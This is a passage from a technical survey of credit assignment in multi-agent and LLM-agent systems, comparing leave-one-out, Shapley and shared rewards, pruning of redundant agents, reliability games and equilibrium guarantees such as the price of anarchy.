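Copies are also the wrong partners when a task needs different skills, since two extra searchers can't replace a missing writer. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer had each rover learn which types of partner to imagine. The rover more often chooses types that have produced a stepping-stone reward, but it still tries others while it is uncertain.

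In teams with three types of rover, this method learned faster than choosing imaginary partners at random, and the reported advantage across experiments was more than 40 percent. Its performance also declined less as the number of types increased to 15. Standard D++ failed to learn coordinated behaviour in these mixed teams, in contrast to the earlier results of Rahmattalabi and colleagues. However, when a rover using the learned method started with a strong but mistaken belief about which types were useful, it ended up choosing among three types almost equally.

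D++ also requires a way to calculate the score of a team that doesn't exist. This is easy if the developer has a formula for the score, but it may take many calculations for each rover at every step. *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models* (Dixit, Airiau and Tumer, 2020) replaces the formula with a model that learns from the scores the team has received. It also adds the model's estimate of its own uncertainty to the stepping-stone reward, so unfamiliar combinations look promising until the rovers have tried them.

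One test of the method arranged sites in two rings, with each site needing three rovers. The inner sites were worth 5 and the outer ones 15, and the rovers started in the centre. D++ teams learned to visit the inner ring and stayed there, because a rover that left its group lowered the team's score. Teams that used the uncertainty bonus took longer to learn but eventually moved to the outer ring. When the inner sites were worth more, these teams explored the outer ring and then came back. The method also worked nearly as well as D++ with the true scoring formula when sites needed up to nine rovers, while a neural network without the uncertainty bonus failed when sites needed more than two.

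### Improving the real partners

Other methods are meant to raise $p$ and $q$ before the components have to succeed together. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (2019), Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues give each agent a simple reward of its own, such as one for getting closer to a site. Each agent learns basic skills from this reward by gradient updates, while a separate evolutionary process selects whole teams by their shared score. The developer regularly copies the agents trained on individual rewards into the evolving population, where they survive only if they help a team.

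Separating the individual and team rewards matters when they conflict. In one example, two rovers have to observe two sites. The first rover can reach either site, but the second can reach only the site closer to both. An individual reward for approaching the nearest site sends both rovers to the closer site. Training on a mixture of the two rewards led to this mistake, and training on the team reward alone taught the rovers nothing useful. With the rewards separated, the first rover learned to go to the more distant site. The developer still has to find an individual reward that teaches useful skills, which is easier for driving to a site than for writing a research plan.

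Another approach is to make the task easier at first. Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer trained rovers on a curriculum that gradually increased the size of the area and the number of rovers a site needed. A rover that can score alone can improve without waiting for a partner, and it can keep what it learns when the requirements rise. Combining the curriculum with difference rewards improved performance in most cases, by up to 56 percent.

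Developers can also reward exploration so that the team finds successful combinations sooner. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) add a reward that compares how familiar a rover's current and previous observations are, given its teammates' observations. Their formal definition favours the more familiar observation, but the procedure they describe reverses the sign before training, so rovers receive a higher reward for less familiar ones.

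The experiments used a single site that needed between three and six rovers to observe it, and the team had exactly that many. Rovers rewarded for exploring on their own never managed to observe the site together, while those given the new reward learned to do so. The experiments didn't include D++ or difference rewards, so they don't show whether improving exploration works better than using imaginary partners.

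### Credit for combinations

Even when a combination succeeds, the developer has to identify which actions worked together. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for teams whose agents act in a fixed order. It fits a model that predicts the team's score from the agents' actions, then uses the model to estimate how much better an agent's action was than its average alternative. This estimate is a version of the aristocrat utility and requires no extra scoring of the system. In its basic form, the model adds up a separate term for each agent's action, so it can't represent complementary actions.

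They tested this weakness with a game called XOR. Each of two agents chooses one of four numbered actions, and the second agent sees the first one's choice. The agents score 1 if both numbers are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise. An even number is therefore a good choice for the second agent only if the first agent also chose one. But the basic model gives the second agent the same credit for an even number whether the first agent's number was even or odd.

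Deshmukh and colleagues then added a term to the model for each of the 16 possible pairs of actions. The model's fit to the rewards on unseen data rose from 0.184 to 0.643, where 1 would be perfect. The average squared error in the second agent's credit fell from 1.742 to 0.643. Regret, which measures how far the team fell short of the best possible reward during training, fell from 0.144 to 0.084. A shared reward gave a regret of 0.104, so individual credit did worse than a shared reward when the model ignored the interaction between actions.

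They also trained teams of language models. When four agents had to agree on the correct answer to a science question, the average reward during training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with a shared reward. The gap was smaller when the reward depended on individual correctness (0.757 against 0.738). For a coding team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer, they grouped similar outputs and included terms for pairs of groups. The average reward rose from 0.867 to 0.948, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81 percent of the gain. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs.

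The number of terms grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten agents with four actions each need 40 terms for individual actions and 720 for pairs, while covering every possible combination would take more than a million. Pair terms also miss interactions among three agents. For example, if three agents each choose a number and the score depends on whether the sum is even, knowing any two of the numbers doesn't help predict the score.

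Even a model with the right terms can learn only from combinations that occur. In the XOR game, random choices succeed half the time, so the model has many successes to learn from. If the searcher and the writer each succeeded 1 percent of the time, only about one in 625 training batches of 16 runs would contain a correct answer. In the other batches, every score would be 0, which would give the model no evidence that the two components had any value together.

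## Redundant components and zero credit

When every run fails, a component's leave-one-out reward is zero because the system doesn't work yet. A component can also score zero because the system works just as well without it. In the either-suffices game, both components score zero for this reason, although the system would lose all its value if the developer removed both.

To see where the missing value goes, remove the two components one after the other. The total loss has two parts:

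$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i,j\})=\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]+\bigl[v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\bigr].$$

The first bracket is component $i$'s leave-one-out reward, and the second is what component $j$ adds after $i$ is removed. In the either-suffices game, they equal 0 and 1 respectively. Leave-one-out never measures the second bracket because the developer puts each component back before removing the next.

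If all components are redundant, each adds the least when it joins all the others. Its leave-one-out reward is therefore the lowest of its marginal contributions and can't exceed its Shapley reward. The reverse holds for complementary components. Jiang and colleagues give an extreme example in which three agents write the same perfect answer and any group of them scores 14. Each agent's Shapley reward is 14/3, or about 4.67, but its leave-one-out reward is 14 − 14 = 0. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this problem mutual masking in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*.

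### What the two zeros do

In training, two perfect duplicates get no learning signal from marginal-contribution rewards, and on average they would get none from a shared reward either, so neither reward maintains their performance. If one searcher's success rate slips from 100 to 60 percent while the other's stays at 100, the system's score doesn't change, and the rewards do nothing to bring the first searcher's rate back up.

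Chen and colleagues ran into the problem while training a single model to find varied solutions to mathematics questions. The components are the eight answers the model writes to each question. A group of correct answers is worth more if their reasoning differs, while $M$ identical correct answers are worth only $\log(1+\eta M)$, where $\eta$ is a constant the developer sets. The method then divides a fixed total reward among the correct answers in proportion to their credit.

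Suppose $\eta=1$ and the model finds three correct answers, two identical and one completely different. With a total reward of 3, Shapley gives each duplicate 0.92 and the different answer 1.16. Leave-one-out gives each duplicate 0.81 and the different answer 1.38, so it penalises duplication more.

When Chen and colleagues replaced Shapley credit with leave-one-out credit, the model's accuracy with one attempt fell from 49.02 to 48.23 percent. Its chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 66.47 to 64.05 percent. These losses are modest, but one model learned from all the credit in this setting, whereas separately trained duplicates don't share what they learn.

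The two zeros can also lead a developer to prune both components. They leave the owner of a backup unpaid, with no reason to keep offering it, even though the backup saves the firm money. If that owner withdraws, the remaining component becomes indispensable and its leave-one-out payment rises from 0 to 1, which is the firm's whole income.

### Pruning one component at a time

A developer can avoid pruning both duplicates by dropping one component at a time and rescoring the rest until every remaining component is worth keeping. In the research assistant where either searcher can find the answer, the planner and the writer each score 1 at first, and each searcher scores 0. After the developer drops one searcher, the planner, the writer and the remaining searcher each score 1, so pruning stops with a team that still works.

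This rescoring is still necessary with Shapley rewards. In this example, each searcher's Shapley reward is 1/12, so a developer who dropped every component below 0.1 would still lose both searchers. In the either-suffices game, where each duplicate gets 1/2, the same developer would keep both and not learn that one is redundant.

Rescoring $n$ components after each removal takes up to $n(n+1)/2$ measurements of reduced systems, because each new round starts from a system that the developer measured in the previous round. For 27 components, that is at most 378 measurements, compared with 27 for a single round.

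The order of removal can also matter. Suppose one generalist can do a whole job alone, and two specialists can do it together. All three score 0 at first. If the developer drops one specialist, the other still scores 0 and can be dropped too, leaving only the generalist. If the developer drops the generalist first, both specialists become necessary and pruning stops with two components. Rescoring avoids a collapse in either case, but it doesn't always find the smallest team. Small losses can also add up across rounds, so the developer should compare each reduced team with both the original team and the previous one.

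*SHARP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prunes agent harnesses, which are the tools, instructions and other software that surround a language model. In a single round, it switches off each module once and keeps those whose removal clearly hurts performance. It then removes the others in an order based on how much computation the harness uses without each one. Finally, it tests the pruned versions on new tasks, which would reveal a collapse in performance before the developer adopted one of them.

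In a test of general question answering, one harness succeeded on 29.44 percent of tasks with all 27 modules, 35.00 percent with only three, and 14.44 percent with none. The drop from three modules to none isn't clear evidence that the three had masked one another's contributions, because the method might have marked them as essential. Another harness, for questions about scientific papers, did best with all its modules.

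If a system stays accurate after pruning, the credit scores weren't necessarily useful, because the system may never have needed many of its agents. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore compares pruning methods with random pruning that keeps the same number of communication links. *Roles with Rails* (2026) ranks agents by credit score but doesn't delete the last role that covers a required capability. When two agents cover the same required capability and both score zero, this rule keeps at least one of them without rescoring, provided that the developer knows in advance what each role can do.

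### When zero is the right score

Some components really are surplus, and all three rules give nothing to a component that adds nothing to any group. Extra agents can even do harm. On tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) found that accuracy peaked within a narrow range of team sizes and that agents with no apparent relevance lowered accuracy and raised costs.

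Zero is also the right score for one of two perfect duplicates when deciding whether to keep it alongside the other, because it adds nothing as long as the other never fails. Suppose that in the either-suffices game, running each one reduces the net value by 0.05. Keeping both gives a net value of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, and keeping one gives 0.95.

Real components do fail, however, and a backup is valuable because of those failures. Bachrach, Meir and colleagues (2012), in *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games*, define a group's value as an average over which of its members happen to work. If component $i$ works with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the value of a group $C$ is

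$$\bar v(C)=\sum_{S\subseteq C}\Bigl[\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{j\in C\setminus S}(1-p_j)\Bigr]v(S).$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that exactly the components in $S$ work. The table applies this formula to the either-suffices game.

| Each component works | One alone | Both | Leave-one-out reward for each | Shapley reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
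| 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.495 |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

At 90 percent reliability, the two fail together 1 percent of the time, so the pair is worth 0.99. The backup adds 0.09, which is its leave-one-out reward. If each component costs 0.05, keeping both gives 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, compared with 0.85 for one. If each costs 0.10, keeping both gives 0.79 and keeping one gives 0.80, so the backup is not worth keeping. A developer who used the Shapley reward as the limit would keep the backup at any cost up to 0.495. At that cost, the pair would yield a net value of 0, while one component would yield 0.405.

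Leave-one-out can therefore value a backup correctly only if the developer measures $v$ with failures included. A test in which nothing fails gives the backup a value of zero. Even a realistic test can miss the backup's value if the test is short. A component makes a difference only when it works and the other fails, which happens in 9 percent of runs. A test of 20 runs has a 15 percent chance of including no such run, in which case the component scores 0.

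The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If both searchers use the same language model and misread the same tables, the pair succeeds only 90 percent of the time, so the second searcher adds nothing.

Averaging over failures can also allow core divisions to reward a backup. In the specialist-and-duplicates game, the only core division gives the specialist everything. But if the specialist always works and each helper independently works 90 percent of the time, the full system produces 0.99 on average, compared with 0.9 without one of the helpers. Core divisions can then give each helper up to the difference, 0.09.

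Bachrach and colleagues show that failures can make an empty core non-empty. In their network, a message can travel through links a and b, through c and d, or through a, e and d. No link is indispensable, so the core is empty if every link always works. They then let a, d and e work half the time, and b and c 10 percent of the time, which gives the network a value of 0.19875. Paying a and d 0.05 each and e the remaining 0.09875 gives every group at least what it could produce on its own. The division in the paper pays b instead of a, which leaves a, c, d and e with only 0.149 when they could produce 0.1625. In the game where either of two components suffices, the core stays empty even with failures. If each component works 90 percent of the time, each must receive at least 0.9, for a total of 1.8, but together they produce only 0.99.

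### Cloned agents and a case of hidden overlap

Jiang and colleagues tested leave-one-out on 50 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with detailed grading criteria. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and the system combined their answers. The researchers scored every group of agents to obtain exact Shapley values. They also tested their own method, SLIC, in which a language model reads one finished run and identifies which agents' statements support each point in the score. SLIC computes Shapley values from these links without running smaller teams.

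The table shows how closely each method matched the exact Shapley values. Rank agreement is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Error is the sum of the differences between each agent's estimated and exact credit.

| Method and team | Rank agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, three agents | 0.575 | 15.08 |
| Leave-one-out, three agents with clones | 0.000 | 21.18 |
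| Leave-one-out, four agents | 0.443 | 14.43 |
| Leave-one-out, four agents with clones | 0.000 | 17.00 |
| SLIC, three agents | 0.814 | 6.61 |
| SLIC, four agents | 0.665 | 5.70 |

The dramatic results with clones appear to follow from the set-up. If every role has an exact clone, removing any one agent changes nothing, so every leave-one-out reward must be 0 and the error equals the total size of the Shapley credits. Rank agreement is undefined when one method gives every agent the same reward, and Jiang and colleagues record it as 0. In their table, the other methods have the same scores in the three-agent clone test as in the test without clones, so the table provides no new evidence about how those methods would handle redundant agents.

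The tests without clones are more informative, because leave-one-out and Shapley rewards already differ there. Jiang and colleagues, who describe this setting as complementary, conclude that leave-one-out loses credit even without redundancy. In their Case 20, agents A, B and C have Shapley rewards of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out rewards of 0, 8 and 0.

Their numbers point to overlap instead. If C adds nothing to any group, the rewards determine the value of every other group. The Shapley rewards sum to 14, so A and B together are worth 14. Removing A costs nothing, so B must be worth 14 alone. Removing B costs 8, so A must be worth 6 alone. These values reproduce the Shapley rewards exactly:

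$$\phi_A=\frac{6+(14-14)}{2}=3,\qquad \phi_B=\frac{14+(14-6)}{2}=11.$$

A's work is worth 6 alone but adds nothing to B's. Even without the assumption about C, the agents can't all be complementary, because leave-one-out rewards would then be at least as high as Shapley rewards. The agents had different assignments, but their answers earned some of the same points.

SLIC can also miss this kind of overlap. In another case, A and B both suggested that a patient's ulcers were cutaneous leishmaniasis, a parasitic skin disease. The statement was worth 7 points, so each agent should have received 3.5. SLIC gave all 7 to A because the language model classified B's more definite wording as not matching the grading criterion. Reading a single run saves computation, but it makes the credit for redundant agents depend on whether a language model identifies their statements as interchangeable.

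### Different meanings of removal

Whether two components are redundant can depend on how the rest of the system responds when one is removed. Suppose the planner sends two identical searchers to find different drug trials, and each searcher could have found both. To measure what each searcher did in that run, the developer can delete one searcher's report from the finished run. The writer then lacks a figure and the answer fails, so each searcher's leave-one-out reward is 1. To test whether the system needs two searchers, the developer can instead rerun the team without one. The planner can then send the other to find both trials, so the answer is still right and each searcher's reward is 0.

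Jiang and colleagues also compared an agent's absence with its corruption, in which they made the agent produce false information. They tested four workflows, with 50 cases each. The table shows the average share of the damage due to three of the five agents in the medical safety workflow.

| Agent's job | When absent | When strongly corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Report the facts of the case | 15% | 33% |
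| Assess the risk | 5% | 35% |
| Recommend the next step | 78% | 32% |

The risk assessor seems almost redundant when it is absent, but it matters as much as any other agent when it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues explain that other agents can sometimes reconstruct missing information but are less likely to correct false information they have been told to use.

The damage from corrupting an agent isn't a good measure of its contribution, though. In another workflow, the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work, yet corrupting that agent could make the score collapse. A reward based on this damage would credit the agent for its position at the end of the chain.

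Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, made the most extensive comparison of such choices. They used four benchmarks:

- PlanCraft, where agents craft items in a version of Minecraft.
- WorkBench, which has office tasks involving email, calendars and customer records.
- BrowseComp-Plus, where agents research questions in a fixed collection of documents.
- LiveCodeBench, which has competitive programming problems.

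Each team had four or five specialised agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 in the main experiments. On each benchmark, the agents worked separately, shared their findings, reported to an orchestrator that assigned the work, or both shared findings and reported to an orchestrator. Lu and colleagues then removed agents, replaced their underlying model with GPT-OSS-120B, or gave them improved prompts. They also asked language models to judge how a team would have done without certain agents. The researchers evaluated the possible groups of agents under each change, so they could calculate exact Shapley values.

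An agent's importance varied greatly depending on whether it was removed, given a different model, or given a better prompt. In every team with an orchestrator, removing it caused the largest loss of any agent, with a Shapley effect of between −0.16 and −0.34 on the success rate. Replacing its model had an effect of between −0.04 and +0.03, so the teams needed an orchestrator but not that particular model. On LiveCodeBench, only one agent could write code. Removing it had an effect of about −0.6 in teams without an orchestrator, while a better prompt for it added only 0.02 to 0.03.

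A developer should therefore measure the effect of the kind of change they plan to make. Lu and colleagues improved the prompt of one agent per team. The average success rate was 44.2 percent when they chose the agent by the Shapley effect of removal, 49.1 percent when they chose it by the Shapley effect of a better prompt, and 48.0 percent when they chose it by the leave-one-out effect of a better prompt. Which change they measured mattered more than whether they used Shapley or leave-one-out.

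The choice of system score affects a component's credit in the same way. Lu and colleagues also tested a team of medical agents on diagnosis and ethics questions. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06. Replacing three agents' models raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered it by 4.6 points.

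### Judging a removal without running it

Asking a language model what would have happened without an agent wasn't a reliable substitute for running the smaller team, though it takes far fewer resources. On PlanCraft, the language model judges misjudged 30 to 52 percent of individual cases, mostly because they predicted success for teams that failed. For PlanCraft teams connected only by an orchestrator, every judge predicted group values less accurately than always guessing the average would have. The judges still ranked those groups fairly well, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.80.

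As a judge, GPT-5.4 was no better overall than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Asking the judge to follow a detailed rubric, revise its answer or vote over several attempts didn't consistently help. Judges did well on LiveCodeBench when the agents worked separately, because a team without its only code writer will obviously fail.

If a judge overestimates how well a reduced team performs while the developer measures the full team directly, the missing agent looks more redundant than it is. This error can lead the developer to prune an agent the team needs. When Lu and colleagues removed the agent that was most expendable according to the judge's scores, success fell in 11 of 16 combinations of benchmark and communication structure. When they instead chose the agent using leave-one-out scores from real removals, success stayed the same or rose in 12 of 16.

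### When leave-one-out is enough

Across the four types of change, the average rank correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. The two methods agreed especially closely when a team had one obviously essential agent, such as the code writer or an orchestrator, partly because both ranked that agent in the same place. When Lu and colleagues recalculated Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation among the other agents fell by 0.113 on average.

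The correlation was much lower on WorkBench, where two agents had the same role and the same tools for email and customer records. In teams without an orchestrator, the correlation for removals was 0.50 when the agents worked separately and 0.10 when they shared their findings. Lu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since either agent could help a smaller team but the second added nothing to the full one. They also found that most agents had leave-one-out scores near zero, so small measurement errors could easily have changed their ranking.

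Despite these differences, the two rankings led to similar success rates. Lu and colleagues applied each change to one agent after another in ranked order and averaged the success rate over all stages. The leave-one-out ranking scored only 0.004 lower than the Shapley ranking on average, compared with a typical success rate of 0.38. The largest difference in any setting was 0.040. With other language models, the average difference was 0.005.

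However, this average can hide a serious pruning mistake. It includes the starting team and the team after every agent has changed, neither of which depends on the ranking. For a team of five, it covers six stages, so a difference of 0.040 could come from a gap of 24 percentage points at a single stage. Lu and colleagues also describe ranking the agents only once, without rescoring them between removals. On WorkBench, removing the lowest-value agent raised success by 3.5 percentage points and cut the text the models processed by 26.5 percent. Removing more agents eventually lowered success by 10 to 24 points, depending on how the agents communicated.

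Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that language models process) than Shapley. For real removals on BrowseComp-Plus, it cost about $1,857 per set of runs, compared with $4,165 for Shapley. The saving is worthwhile if the developer plans to change only one agent, because leave-one-out directly measures the effect of that change. It also helps find an agent that the team clearly can't do without. In the experiments with other language models, leave-one-out and Shapley ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings.

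Two methods that rank agents similarly may still pay them differently, because payments depend on the size of the scores. Agreement between rankings also doesn't make it safe to remove several low-scoring agents together. To check whether it is safe, the developer can take one extra measurement with all the near-zero agents removed. If the system still works as well, it doesn't need any of them. If performance falls, some of them may be substitutes for one another, and the developer can instead remove one at a time, rescoring the rest after each removal. For five agents, the initial scores and this check take 7 measurements, compared with 32 for exact Shapley values.

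## Where separately learning components end up

A credit score is calculated for a team whose behaviour is fixed. During training, however, all the components adjust their behaviour at the same time, each to raise its own reward, so the choice of reward also affects which combinations of behaviour the team can settle into.

A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if no component can raise its own reward by changing only its own action. A system can have several equilibria with different values. The price of anarchy is the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest value the system could reach. The price of stability is the value of the best equilibrium divided by the same maximum. If a system could reach 10 and has equilibria worth 5 and 8, its price of anarchy is 0.5 and its price of stability is 0.8. Some researchers invert these fractions, so 0.5 becomes 2.

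Much of the theory comes from engineers who wanted robots or sensors to divide up work without central control. *Distributed Welfare Games* (Marden and Wierman, 2013) studies how to design rewards for such systems. In these games, each component chooses among tasks, the value of each task depends on which components choose it, and only those components receive its rewards. If a task has value $w(j)$ when $j$ interchangeable components choose it, leave-one-out gives each of them $w(j)-w(j-1)$, and Shapley gives each an equal share, $w(j)/j$.

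### Two workers and a shared task

Suppose a shared task is worth 1 if one worker does it and 4 if two do. Each worker also has a private task worth 2.5, so the total is highest, at 5, when both do their private tasks.

If both workers start on the shared task, leave-one-out pays each of them 4 − 1 = 3. A private task would pay 2.5, so both stay and the system earns only 4. The system would earn 5 if both took private tasks. That is also an equilibrium, because a worker who returned alone to the shared task would earn 1, but the workers would have to switch together to reach it. Shapley pays each of them only 4/2 = 2 on the shared task, so one leaves to earn 2.5. The other would then earn 1 by staying, so it leaves too, and the system earns 5.

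The result reverses if the second worker's private task is worth only 0.5. The best plan is then for both workers to share, for a total of 4. Under leave-one-out, they reach this plan from any starting point. Under Shapley, the first worker still leaves to get 2.5 instead of 2, and the total falls to 3.5.

### What the components climb

In a potential game, a single function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a component's reward whenever that component alone changes its action. Under leave-one-out, the system's value is the potential, because a component that changes its action changes its own reward and the system's value by the same amount.

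The combination of actions with the highest system value is therefore an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1, as Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) point out in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*. If components have finitely many actions and change them one at a time, each to raise its own reward, every change also raises the system's value, so they eventually stop at an equilibrium.

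A shared reward gives each component the same incentives as a marginal-contribution reward, so it has the same equilibria, including bad ones such as the one worth 4.

Shapley rewards have a different potential. Let $v(S;a)$ be the value the group $S$ would produce alone if its members acted as they do in the combination $a$. The potential, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in the 1980s, is

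$$P(a)=\sum_{\varnothing\ne S\subseteq N}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,v(S;a).$$

With two components, this is half the sum of what the pair produces together and what each produces alone. The table compares the two potentials in the example where both private tasks are worth 2.5.

| Workers' choices | System's value (leave-one-out potential) | Shapley potential |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the shared task | 4 | 3 |
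| One shared, one private | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Both on private tasks | 5 | 5 |

Under leave-one-out, the workers would have to drop from 4 to 3.5 before reaching 5, and neither will take the first step. The Shapley potential rises all the way because it also counts how the workers would do alone, and alone they would do poorly on the shared task. But its highest point isn't always the system's best combination, so Shapley rewards can lead a component to pick the worse system.

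Some learning rules, such as log-linear learning, can escape a poor equilibrium because components usually pick the best action but occasionally try one with a lower reward. Such rules tend to find the highest point of the potential, which under leave-one-out is the best system. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, caution that the time this takes is either unknown or grows exponentially with the size of the game. They therefore look for guarantees that cover every equilibrium.

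### Guarantees for complementary components

Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, calculated such a guarantee for tasks where each extra worker adds at least as much as the one before. They assumed that a task's value depends only on the number of workers, and that all tasks follow the same pattern $w(j)$, scaled up or down, with $w(1)=1$. If a rule pays each of $j$ workers $f(j)$, with $f(1)=1$ and $f(j)$ never below 1, the price of anarchy for up to $n$ workers is

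$$\frac{n}{w(n)}\cdot\frac{1}{\max_j\,\bigl[j f(j)/w(j)\bigr]}.$$

The expression in brackets is the total reward at a task divided by the value produced there. The guarantee shrinks in proportion to the largest such ratio. Equal sharing, which here is the Shapley reward, never gives out more than the value produced and achieves $n/w(n)$, the best possible guarantee. Leave-one-out does worse. For example, if one worker produces 1 and two produce 4, equal sharing guarantees 2/4 = 1/2 of the optimum, but leave-one-out guarantees only 1/3 because its rewards total 6, which is 1.5 times the value produced.

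Both fractions arise when workers stay on a less valuable task because neither gains by switching alone. Suppose two workers are on task A, which yields 1 with one worker and 4 with two. Task B yields three times as much, 3 with one worker and 12 with two. Under leave-one-out, each worker earns 3 on A and would earn 3 by moving alone to B. Neither has a reason to move, so the system earns 4 when it could earn 12. Under equal sharing, each worker earns only 2 on A, so one moves to B and the other follows. But if B yields only twice as much as A, moving alone would also earn a worker 2, so both can remain stuck on A, and the system earns 4 when it could earn 8.

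Equal sharing has the best guarantee, but so does any rule that gives each worker at least 1 and at most an equal share, including a flat reward of 1 per worker. The gain over leave-one-out therefore comes from avoiding excessive rewards, not from anything specific to the Shapley formula.

Even the best guarantee is weak when components depend heavily on one another. If $j$ workers produce $j^2$, equal sharing guarantees only 1/10 of the optimum for ten workers, and leave-one-out guarantees 1/19. In the both-needed game, if each component can also do nothing, both doing nothing is an equilibrium worth 0 under every rule compared here. This dependence also weakens the learning signals of components whose partners rarely succeed.

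These figures describe only the worst equilibrium on the worst possible set of tasks. Leave-one-out still has the advantage when the team starts near the best combination, because no component then gains by moving away from it.

### Guarantees for redundant components

When components are redundant, the guarantees are much stronger. Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that every equilibrium is worth at least half the optimum under three conditions, which Marden and Roughgarden restate:

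- The system's value is submodular.
- Each component's reward is at least its leave-one-out reward.
- The rewards add up to no more than the system's value.

The proof also assumes that extra work never lowers the system's value. Suppose a team is in an equilibrium worth $E$. For each component, add an imaginary copy that does what the component would do in the best combination. Because of diminishing returns, each copy adds no more than the component itself would add by switching to that action. The component's reward for switching would be at least that much, and at an equilibrium it can't exceed the component's current reward. The current rewards sum to at most $E$, so the copies add at most $E$ in total. The enlarged team is worth at most $2E$ and does everything the best combination does, so the optimum is also at most $2E$.

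Leave-one-out and Shapley rewards both meet the conditions. Shapley rewards add up to exactly the system's value, while leave-one-out rewards add up to at most that much when components are redundant. The shared reward adds up to far more, but it has the same equilibria as leave-one-out, so it has the same guarantee.

Each rule can still lead to a poor result, as two examples with searchers show. In both, a source is worth the same whether one searcher or two read it. In the first example, source A is worth 10, B is worth 11 and C is worth 1. Searcher 1 can read A or B, and searcher 2 can read B or C. The best plan is for searcher 1 to read A and searcher 2 to read B, for a total of 21. Suppose they start with searcher 1 at B and searcher 2 at C, for a total of 12. Under leave-one-out, neither moves, because searcher 1 would drop from 11 to 10 by switching to A, and searcher 2 would drop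 from 1 to 0 by switching to B. Under Shapley, searcher 2 would get half of B, or 5.5, so it moves there. Searcher 1's share then falls to 5.5, so it moves to A, and the total rises to 21.

In the second example, two searchers can both read a shared source worth 10, and each also has its own source worth 3. The best total is 13, with one searcher at the shared source and the other at its own. Leave-one-out leads to this total because a searcher earns nothing for duplicating the other's reading, so one of them leaves for the source worth 3. Under Shapley, each earns 5 at the shared source, so both stay and the total is only 10. This is the only equilibrium under Shapley, so a better starting point wouldn't help.

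Choosing sources so that the team covers as much value as possible is a covering problem. Martin Gairing designed a reward rule for such problems that guarantees about 63 percent of the optimum, or $1-1/e$, where $e$ is about 2.718. In a version for up to ten components, a component gets the full value of a source if it is the only reader. If two components read the source, each gets 0.418 of the value, and if three do, each gets 0.254. A duplicate therefore gets less than an equal share but more than the zero it would get under leave-one-out. The rewards don't add up to the system's value, since two readers of a source together get only 0.836 of its value.

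Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, proved that there is a trade-off between the guarantees for the worst and best equilibria. The table gives the guaranteed fraction of the optimum for covering problems with many components.

| Reward | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal sharing (Shapley) | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
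| Gairing's rule | about 0.63 | about 0.63 |

Among rules that depend only on a source's value and how many components chose it, and that never pay each component more when others join, leave-one-out is the only one that always keeps the optimum as an equilibrium. Any of these rules that guarantees more than half the optimal value at the worst equilibrium lacks this property. In the second example, Gairing's rule would pay each searcher 4.18 at the popular source, so both would stay there, just as under Shapley.

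The developer can avoid the trade-off by giving the components more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues switch each component between leave-one-out and Gairing's rule, depending on the value of the best source that nobody has covered. This guarantees about 63 percent of the optimal value at the worst equilibrium and keeps the optimum as an equilibrium. When some components instead can't observe what others chose, *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) finds that leave-one-out is the best rule for covering problems.

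The differences between rules were smaller in simulations than in their worst-case guarantees. Paccagnan and Marden simulated 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles chose targets and each had an 80 percent chance of hitting its target. The guarantees for this setting were 0.556 for leave-one-out, 0.568 for equal sharing and 0.688 for the best designed rule. The worst simulated results were 0.715, 0.744 and 0.802, respectively. Equal sharing did slightly better than leave-one-out, but Paccagnan and Marden say it isn't clear whether this holds for redundant components in general.

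### Before and without an equilibrium

An equilibrium guarantee is of little use if training stops before the components reach equilibrium. *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose components start idle and take turns, each choosing its best action once. The guarantees depend on a number $C$ between 0 and 1 that measures how quickly the value added by extra components falls. After one round, a shared reward guarantees $1/(1+C)$ of the optimum, and so does leave-one-out, because it leads to the same choices. The best rule designed for a single round guarantees $1-C/2$, and the best long-run guarantee is $1-C/e$. If $C$ is 0.5, these guarantees are 67, 75 and 82 percent.

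Running a few more rounds doesn't improve the short-run guarantee. A rule designed for the best long-run result can do arbitrarily badly in the first round. In a training run with a limited budget, leave-one-out might therefore be safer than a rule with a better price of anarchy.

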